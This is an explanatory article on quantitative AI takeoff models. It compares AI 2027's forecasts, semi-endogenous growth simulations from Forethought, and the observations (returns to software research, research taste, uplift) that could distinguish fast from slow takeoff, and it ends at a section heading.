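# Observations that would discriminate between fast and slow quantitative AI takeoff models

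## How takeoff models turn research inputs into faster AI progress

AI takeoff is the period between AI that can do all of a leading lab's coding and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, and a slow one lasts several years or more. Several groups have built quantitative models whose forecasts of takeoff's length differ by a factor of ten or more. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, built one family of models. Semi-endogenous growth models borrow their equations from the economics of innovation. Compute-centric models start from the amount of computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, adds AI's effects on the wider economy.

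Almost all of these models contain the same feedback loop. AI does some AI research, which yields better algorithms, so a lab gets more capability from each unit of computing power ("compute"). The more capable AI then does more of the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention a small early case in which AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, discovered algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The modelers disagree about how strong the loop is, and in particular whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner or later.

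### The law of motion

Most of the models describe the loop with some version of one equation, often called the Jones model. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu it reads:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

- A is software efficiency, the capability a lab obtains from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- K is experiment compute, which a lab spends on testing ideas. L is research labor, human and AI together. The function F combines the two into a single quantity, research effort.
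- λ (at most 1) is a penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes software efficiency rise only 1.4 times as fast.
- φ captures how past progress affects further progress. Below 1, each additional percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because the easy ideas go first. Above 1, percentage gains get easier.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.

Effective compute, the usual stand-in for a model's capability, is A multiplied by the compute used in training. A lab can raise it by finding better algorithms or buying more chips.

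The two exponents combine into one number, r = λ/(1−φ), called the returns to software research. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency settles into steady growth at the rate where the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That rate is r times the growth rate of effort, so r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2.

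If φ is below 1, a one-time jump in research effort speeds up progress at once, but progress then drifts back toward its old rate as ideas get harder to find. Progress stays faster only if effort also keeps growing faster, and hiring more people can raise that growth only so far.

Once AI does all the work of AI research, hiring no longer limits the supply of research labor. The supply is then the number of AI copies a lab can run, which rises in proportion to software efficiency. If research effort rises in proportion to labor and compute is not a bottleneck, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. For example, with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time.

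The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes a month, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take about 7.5 months in the first case, where r is above 1, and 14 in the second, where r is below 1. If it takes six months, the totals are 45 and 84 months. Over a range like this, the initial speed matters at least as much as whether r is above or below 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) accordingly uses separate parameters for the initial speed-up and for r, along with others for diminishing returns to parallel labor and for how far software can improve before it hits its limits.

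The loop also runs, more weakly, before full automation. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, describes the mechanism with a deliberately simple model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, fast enough that they never cause delays, humans can spend all their time on the rest. This makes their labor 1/(1−f) times as productive, a multiplier of 2 when AI does half the tasks, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a multiplier of 1.33 to 2.

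In the same model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes a wide range for the curve's steepness, with the increase in effective compute needed to raise f from 50% to 73% running from about 4.5-fold to about 67-fold. Kwa calls these values "basically educated guesses", yet the forecast date of 99% automation is more sensitive to this parameter and the one for ideas getting harder to find than to any of the others.

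### When labor multiplies and compute does not

AI can multiply research labor much faster than anyone can build data centers. How much the extra labor speeds up AI progress depends on the form of F.

The simplest choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which research effort is K^γ · L^(1−γ), where K is compute, L is labor, and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights, quadrupling labor while holding compute fixed doubles research effort, because the square root of 4 is 2. Each additional unit of labor helps less than the last, but research effort can keep growing without limit.

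The more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It adds a parameter, σ, that measures how readily labor can replace experiment compute. The two inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the CES form becomes Cobb-Douglas. Kwa (2026), writing about a different pair of inputs (coding and the rest of a researcher's job), compares complements to left and right shoes and substitutes to butter and margarine. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and compute held fixed, four times the labor gives 1.6 times the research effort, and no amount of labor gives more than twice.

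The table shows research effort relative to the starting point, with compute fixed and equal weights throughout.

| Labor multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

Whitfill and Wu work out when software efficiency would grow explosively after full automation if compute stays fixed, and the condition depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, r greater than 1. If σ equals 1, only labor's share of r counts, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, φ itself has to exceed 1. A φ above 1 is hard to believe, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers. Their estimates of σ are 2.58 or about zero, depending on how they specify the model, so it is unclear which condition applies.

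These conditions describe the long-run outcome, and a takeoff can finish before the long-run limit matters. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling on research effort is 1 divided by the weight on compute. A weight of 0.5 gives the ceiling of 2 in the table, but a weight of 0.05 would give a ceiling of 20, which would allow a great deal of progress before compute limits further gains. In reality, compute also grows, and each new data center raises the ceiling.

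### Uplift, speedup and pace

"AI has made our researchers four times as productive" and "AI progress is going four times as fast" are very different claims, but public debate often conflates them. At least three quantities are involved.

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up everything a human researcher does, with experiment compute unchanged. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it by comparing a company's present situation with one in which its staff have no AI tools but do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times faster. The uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two. Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less, because large teams have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

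Output counts measure uplift even less directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.8 from that figure, assuming that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and that AI helps only with coding.

Software speedup is the factor by which AI raises the rate of software progress. It is smaller than the uplift whenever software progress also depends on experiments. Capability pace is the rate at which a lab's models improve on a capability index, relative to an earlier period. It depends on both software and training compute.

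Redwood Research calculates how much a fourfold uplift in researchers' speed would accelerate AI progress. It assumes that software progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and on experiment compute to the power 0.45. The parallel-work penalty doesn't apply, because the uplift is in speed rather than headcount. Software progress therefore becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood also assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from software and one third from larger training runs. AI labor speeds up only the software part, so overall progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

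The exponents are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Redwood Research also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, the same fourfold uplift gives a capability pace of about 1.3 or 2.1, respectively.

In the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentioned a fourfold productivity uplift and estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood's central figures put the requirement at about 5-fold. Redwood's calculation would give 40-fold only if the labor exponent were about 0.25, which would make compute a much tighter bottleneck.

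Working backward through the chain, from capability pace to uplift, gives large numbers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the headline result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is that the pace of capability progress roughly doubled. If AI labor caused all of the doubling, software progress must have more than doubled in speed, perhaps reaching 2.5 to 3 times its earlier pace. Simple averages of software and compute progress give the same range. A two-thirds software share implies 2.5, and the even split that Davidson and Houlden assume implies 3. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift is the square of the software speedup. Allowing for some doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra estimates an uplift of about 4 to 9.

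Cotra then adjusts the estimate because φ is below 1. Several months of faster progress have already used up ideas that would otherwise have lasted longer, so holding the new pace takes more labor than reaching it did. This raises the estimate of the current uplift to about 10, which Cotra calls very uncertain.

The backward calculation is valid only if AI labor caused the faster progress. A lab's capabilities will also improve faster if it starts buying training compute faster, even without a feedback loop.

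### What makes an observation discriminating

An observation helps to choose between two models only if its probability is clearly different under each. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the observation's probability under one model by its probability under the other. If someone considers a fast and a slow model equally likely, then sees something that had a 60% chance under the fast model and a 15% chance under the slow one, the likelihood ratio is 4. They should then raise their probability for the fast model from 50% to 80%.

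A rising benchmark score does little to discriminate between fast and slow takeoff models. Every takeoff model has AI improving for years before full automation, if only because labs keep adding compute. If the fast model gave a 99% chance that scores would rise this year and the slow model gave 97%, a rise would have a likelihood ratio of 1.02 and would move a reader from 50% to 50.5% confidence in the fast model. Ten such benchmarks would bring the reader only to about 55% even if they were independent, and they aren't, since the same AI systems drive all the scores up.

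Accelerating improvement in AI capabilities is better evidence for fast takeoff than improvement alone, but it can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four capability metrics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appear to drive this acceleration. A new training method can cause a one-time increase in the rate of progress without any help from automated research, and a slow-takeoff model can easily account for such an increase.

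The models' predictions must also differ before full automation, or the observation that separates them will come too late to warn anyone. Older data help little. Kwa judged in a February 2026 note that testing the model against data from before 2026 is likely infeasible, because automation is the main effect in the model and was minimal before 2025. When AI contributes almost nothing to research, a strong feedback loop and a weak one produce nearly the same history.

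The table of research effort shows the same problem. At four times the labor, the three values of σ imply efforts of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.25, and ordinary measurement error could easily be larger than the differences between them. At ten times the labor, they imply 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3. If a lab knew its researcher uplift was about ten, had held experiment compute steady, and found software progress running three times as fast, it would have strong evidence against σ = 0.5 with equal weights, where the ceiling is 2. Someone who thinks labor and compute are complements could still argue that compute's weight is less than one half, which would raise the ceiling. To rule that out, the lab would need measurements at several levels of uplift or a separate estimate of the weight.

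## What the AI 2027 authors' models predict before full automation

The case for a fast takeoff in AI 2027 and its successor models rests mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Compute limits how many experiments a lab can run, but a lab with better taste learns more from each one. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that picks much better experiments but does nothing to speed up their implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Such an AI could still more than double the pace of research. The example is a reply to critics, who often argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times as fast.

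They also think research taste can still improve a great deal. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was about six times faster, with a factor of 3.25 from taste alone. The forecasts depend heavily on these answers, even though the sample is small. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign that the best humans are near a limit, and they guess that better experiment selection could eventually make AI at least 1,000 times as productive as top researchers.

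### The April 2025 forecast

The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does a lab's coding 30 times as fast as the lab's best coder and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does the same for all of AI research, including research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the lab's median researcher and its best. A superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

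For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would need without AI help or extra compute. They then divided that time by the software speedup from AI, which they call the "AI R&D progress multiplier". The multiplier rises during the step. The table gives their median estimates.

| Milestone | Software speedup | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
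|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of no gap at all) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

The whole takeoff has a median length of about a year, but the uncertainty is very large. The 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

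Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research 5-fold, far less than the roughly 100-fold speedup in coding itself, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to run next. They multiplied several smaller gains, such as concentrating compute on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times) and wasting less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2 times). The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

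Kokotajlo and Lifland used a different method for the SAR. They guessed from informal polls that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their current speed, and extrapolated that those with a thirtieth would work at 22%. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own time, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best. They roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which gave a speedup of about 26. A second survey-based calculation gave 24.

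When they extended the method behind the superhuman coder's speedup of 5 to the SAR, it gave 417, which they discarded as too high. The two speedups therefore come from different methods, whose results for the SAR differ by a factor of 16. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

Their estimates also imply that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the value of AI research labor about four times. Tom Davidson, whose work with Houlden uses a similar parameter, put the number at about 1.2. Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses capabilities that old algorithms might not reach at any scale. Davidson already doubles the raw estimate to allow for this, but they think this adjustment is too small.

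*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project scenario that this forecast accompanied, gives dated speedups for a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain. It attributes about half of normal AI progress to software and half to compute. The last column uses that split to calculate the pace of capability progress, assuming compute grows at its usual rate.

| Date in the scenario | Software speedup | Implied capability pace |
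|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Just before January 2027 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 (superhuman coder) | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

Most of the increase comes after coding is fully automated, so before then an outside observer could use only the first three rows. In January 2027, OpenBrain's AI is almost as good as top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of the lab's scientists.

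### Coding, then taste, then self-improvement

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the authors' separate timelines and takeoff models with a single model that includes growth in compute and tracks coding and taste separately.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a leading lab's whole coding staff. This is a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder because the AC only has to match the existing staff. The original version of the model estimated the AC's arrival date by extrapolating METR's time horizons, and later versions can also use uplift or revenue.

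In the second stage, AI research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which produces a SAR. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI taste is already good when the AC arrives, or if taste improves quickly afterward.

In the third stage, AI does all the research on its own successors. Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stops accelerating and the lab has to wait for more compute.

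In the model, faster coding alone can't sustain the acceleration. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labor gives a software speedup of about 15 times if research taste and experiment compute stay at today's levels. At that point, a lab can code any experiment instantly but lacks the compute to run more of them. Improving research taste doesn't hit a limit this early, because a fivefold improvement makes the same experiment compute as useful as five times the amount.

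### The taste-only singularity

The fastest simulated takeoffs usually involve what the authors call a taste-only singularity. After full automation, each doubling of the software speedup takes less time than the one before, even if compute and coding stop improving. Whether this happens depends on two parameters:

- β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed for a tenfold gain in software efficiency. It is higher when ideas get harder to find faster.
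- m is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that a lab gets, through better taste, from a tenfold gain in software efficiency.

The doublings speed up if m is greater than β. Suppose β is 1, so that each tenfold gain in software efficiency takes ten times as much research as the last. If a tenfold gain makes AI taste 20 times as good, the lab does ten times the work at 20 times the speed, and the next gain takes half as long. If taste becomes only five times as good, the next gain takes twice as long.

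The condition m > β is closely related to r > 1. Ignoring the penalty for parallel work, β is 1/r, so the condition becomes m × r > 1. The simple version of the loop, in which the extra effort comes from running more copies of the AI, is equivalent to setting m to 1. In a taste-only singularity, effort rises because the AI chooses better experiments, so someone who thinks extra copies would soon run out of compute for experiments could still accept this kind of singularity.

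The authors estimate β from the history of AI progress. They have much less evidence for m, which they build from two guesses. The first is the gap in taste between a lab's median and best researchers, which they get mostly from surveys. The second is how quickly AI taste moves through the human range, which they infer from how quickly AI has passed through that range at other skills. Lifland told AXRP that the second question "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least", though it is the most important input to m.

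With Lifland's median parameters there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling of the speedup takes 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 model, each took about 0.7 times as long. However, the doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model. By the equations above, m would have to be only about a quarter higher than in the median case for the doublings to stop lengthening.

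Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so a takeoff can be fast even without the singularity. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. Lifland's own forecast is higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Labs could also shift toward research that needs less compute.

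In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made two changes to the model with opposing effects. The model now simulates the training run that a lab needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised the estimates behind m after seeing unpublished results from a test of research taste. The estimated gap between median and top taste rose from 3.7-fold to 4-fold, and the estimated speed at which AI crosses the human range rose from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Together these increases raise m by roughly 16%. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speed was already 3, which partly explains why Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland.

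### Why the authors now expect smaller speedups before full automation

With Lifland's median parameters, the old timelines model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. About two years of this five-year difference arise because AI has a smaller effect on AI research before that milestone in the newer model. The AI Futures Project attributes that change to two problems in the old model.

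One was an error about diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. But the speedup is relative to researchers working without AI at the same time, and progress slows for both as ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's extreme case, algorithms are already almost as good as they can be, so an AI with a millionfold speedup would make very little progress, though it would transform research if someone brought it back to the present.

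The old model also made the speedup rise too early on the way to the superhuman coder. Half of the excess speedup came from a bug in the interpolation, and the other half came from an optimistic choice of method.

Modeling research as dependent on experiment compute as well as labor delays the milestone by another year. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and updated parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons, add the final year.

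These corrections make the model harder to test. Unlike a slow-takeoff model, the old version implied a strong feedback loop well before the superhuman coder. In the new version, much of the difference between a fast and a slow takeoff comes from how taste improves after the AC arrives.

### What to look for before the Automated Coder

The clearest numerical prediction is for coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding, which is narrower than researcher uplift. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. It would then reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. Kokotajlo expects about 20 at the AC milestone, while the full model gives 32 in the median case.

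If coding uplift stalled at 3 or 4 for a year, the AC would come later than Kokotajlo expects. The stall would also be some evidence for a slower takeoff, because short timelines and fast takeoffs are correlated in the model. Doublings speed up as sharply as in the April 2025 model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder in 2027 would therefore favor sharply accelerating doublings by a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is real, because a later AC would start with far more compute.

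The software speedup should rise with coding uplift, but by much less. If coding uplift reached 10 while software progress barely sped up, the model's ceiling of about 15 on the software speedup from coding alone would look far too high, and compute would be a tighter bottleneck than the model assumes.

Taste matters most for takeoff. The model predicts a fast takeoff only if AI's taste is well into the human range by the time coding is automated and is still improving quickly. If successive AI systems became much better at coding but hardly better at choosing experiments, that would be strong evidence for a low m. An AC could still arrive soon, but there would be little reason to expect superintelligence within a year of it.

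Even that result would be stronger evidence against the fast-takeoff parameters than against the model, which already gives a 57% chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected to see little evidence about takeoff speeds over the following year. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of particular parameters.

### How the 2025 predictions fared

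In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in a note added in July. The fuller August update put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they are combined.

The results varied a lot between metrics. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Compute grew mostly on schedule, though the largest training runs may not have. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. Time horizons at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

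The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the software speedup had reached only 17% of what they predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. This criticism is serious because the speedup, unlike benchmark growth, measures the feedback loop directly. The AI Futures Project replied that much of the gap came from the starting point. The scenario was published before a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and its authors had overestimated the speedup in early 2025. By their revised estimates, the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was at the beginning of the year.

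At 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to mid-2028 through mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. AI-driven acceleration has since gone from well behind the scenario's schedule to ahead of it, at least at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that METR's estimates for the company put it five months ahead.

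## What semi-endogenous growth models predict before full automation

Semi-endogenous growth models have no separate term for research taste. They use the equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which ideas get harder to find. Growth is called "semi-endogenous" because it comes from research inside the model but fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that with a fixed population, Jones's equation doesn't allow even steady exponential growth. Jones explained past growth as the result of better technology supporting more people, and so more researchers.

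AI would make that cycle much shorter, because a lab could run more AI researchers as soon as its software improved, without waiting for a new generation of scientists to grow up.

### The Forethought simulations

The main application to AI comes from the research organization Forethought, whose *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback loop with a toy model. In the model, AIs write papers, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AIs. Progress accelerates even if each doubling takes more papers than the last, as long as it takes fewer than twice as many.

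Davidson and Houlden turned this into a simulation. It starts when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute stays constant. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
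| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A fourth parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of software progress doubles when the amount of parallel research labor doubles. Its median is 0.3. It affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Surveys of AI researchers put the initial speedup at a factor of 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question. A simple formula gave 15, because thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by about 5.5 and having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by another 2.8. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below all four estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

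Their estimate of r depends at least as much on adjustments as on measurement. They start from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition, double it because more efficient training also produces smarter AI, and raise it again, to about 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy new ideas by moving to new hardware scales. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to account for returns that worsen over time.

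The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. They add four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, since people see little data for the size of their brains and much of it is irrelevant to their work. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or about two years' worth of progress, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

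The results are probabilities that software alone will squeeze several years of recent AI progress into a short period.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden split AI progress evenly between software and compute, so three years' worth of AI progress here means six years' worth of software progress. They estimate, very roughly, that superintelligence is about ten years' worth of progress beyond the starting point. With that estimate, the model gives a nearly 20% chance of a fast takeoff, before counting any growth in compute. The AI Futures Model, with Lifland's parameters, gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year. The starting points differ somewhat, but the two forecasts are much more similar than the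 arguments behind them.

### Five doublings at fixed compute

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. The table shows how many days each of the first five doublings takes if r stays at 1.5 or 0.7. The first two columns of results use Forethought's simpler formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The other two use Davidson and Houlden's version, which multiplies the exponent by p, here 0.3.

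| Doubling | r = 1.5, simple | r = 0.7, simple | r = 1.5, p = 0.3 | r = 0.7, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 24 | 41 | 28 | 33 |
| 3 | 19 | 55 | 26 | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 74 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 12 | 100 | 23 | 43 |
| Total | 101 | 300 | 133 | 183 |

In the simple version, the two cases are far apart by the fifth doubling. If r stayed at 1.5, efficiency would become infinite after about five months, which is one reason the simulations need a limit. With p at 0.3, the same two values of r produce fairly similar growth over the first five doublings, so someone who saw only those doublings could have trouble telling the cases apart, especially if each measurement were off by 20%.

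Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. With r at 0.7 in the simple version, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. After full automation, the same improvement would start from AI that was already as good as human researchers.

### Why r is the number to measure

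These models don't favor either a fast or a slow takeoff without a more precise estimate of r. Davidson and Houlden's range for r gives only about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. Researchers can estimate r before full automation because it relates research effort to software progress whether humans or AIs do the research. The other two main parameters are harder to estimate early. The full initial speedup appears only when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the limits may stay unknown until progress slows.

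At the median initial speedup of 8, with p at 0.3 and r held fixed, three years' worth of AI progress takes about four and a half months if r is 1.5 and two and a half years if r is 0.7. At the low-end speedup of 2, the same progress takes 18 months even if r is 1.5. A high r is therefore strong evidence for acceleration, but a fast takeoff also needs a reasonably large initial speedup.

The speed of AI progress before automation is much weaker evidence. In one variant of the simulation, AI initially speeds up software progress by 10%, and the speedup grows over five years to its full value, a factor of 2 to 32. This variant raises the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, mainly because it starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. But Davidson and Houlden assumed the five-year ramp rather than deriving it from the model. A lab whose software progress had doubled in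 speed would learn roughly how far up the ramp it was, but very little about r.

Even a good estimate of r does not determine p. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with r at about 1.4, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

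That result depends on λ, the parallel-work exponent, being 1.4, whereas Jones's model normally caps it at 1. At 1.4, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years, so two forecasts with the same r could differ by a factor of four in takeoff time. A large initial speedup would shorten the six years, but the example doesn't include one.

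The equations also assume that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a lab may have to train a new model first, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is. It could do so only if the cycle time shrank toward zero.

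Davidson and Houlden tested a variant in which the lab uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the probabilities changed by only a percentage point or two. The variant assumes that labs can keep shortening the runs. Outsiders could partly observe whether they do from the time between model generations. If training cycles stayed at three months while efficiency rose quickly, runaway growth would look less likely, though four very large improvements in a year could still amount to a fast takeoff.

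### Tests that work under partial automation

Forethought's condition applies when AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a condition for the period when AI does only part of it. Tadepalli starts by objecting to the assumption that software progress simply adds researchers. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best scientists, which is hard to believe.

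Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same compute over more tasks.

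The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The capability estimate is based partly on METR's time horizons, so any problems with that measure affect it too. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the loop.

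In the simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produce sustained acceleration, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth do. Finding that real efficiency growth is in the fastest fifth would favor sustained acceleration by a likelihood ratio of about 6. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so it is currently hard to measure.

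In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole loop by estimating how much AI research productivity rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or compute only if each point raises productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched. Over a ten-point gain, that compounds to about a 2.4-fold rise in productivity, short of the fourfold rise the threshold requires.

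As of September 2026, this test favored a slow takeoff. But Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, though they derive it from engineers' reported productivity gains, which are weak evidence. A further rise toward 15% would be evidence for a faster takeoff, because it would mean that each gain in capability was contributing more to the next. Meeting the threshold briefly wouldn't guarantee a fast takeoff, since bottlenecks could weaken the feedback loop again.

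### Counting copies or tracking taste

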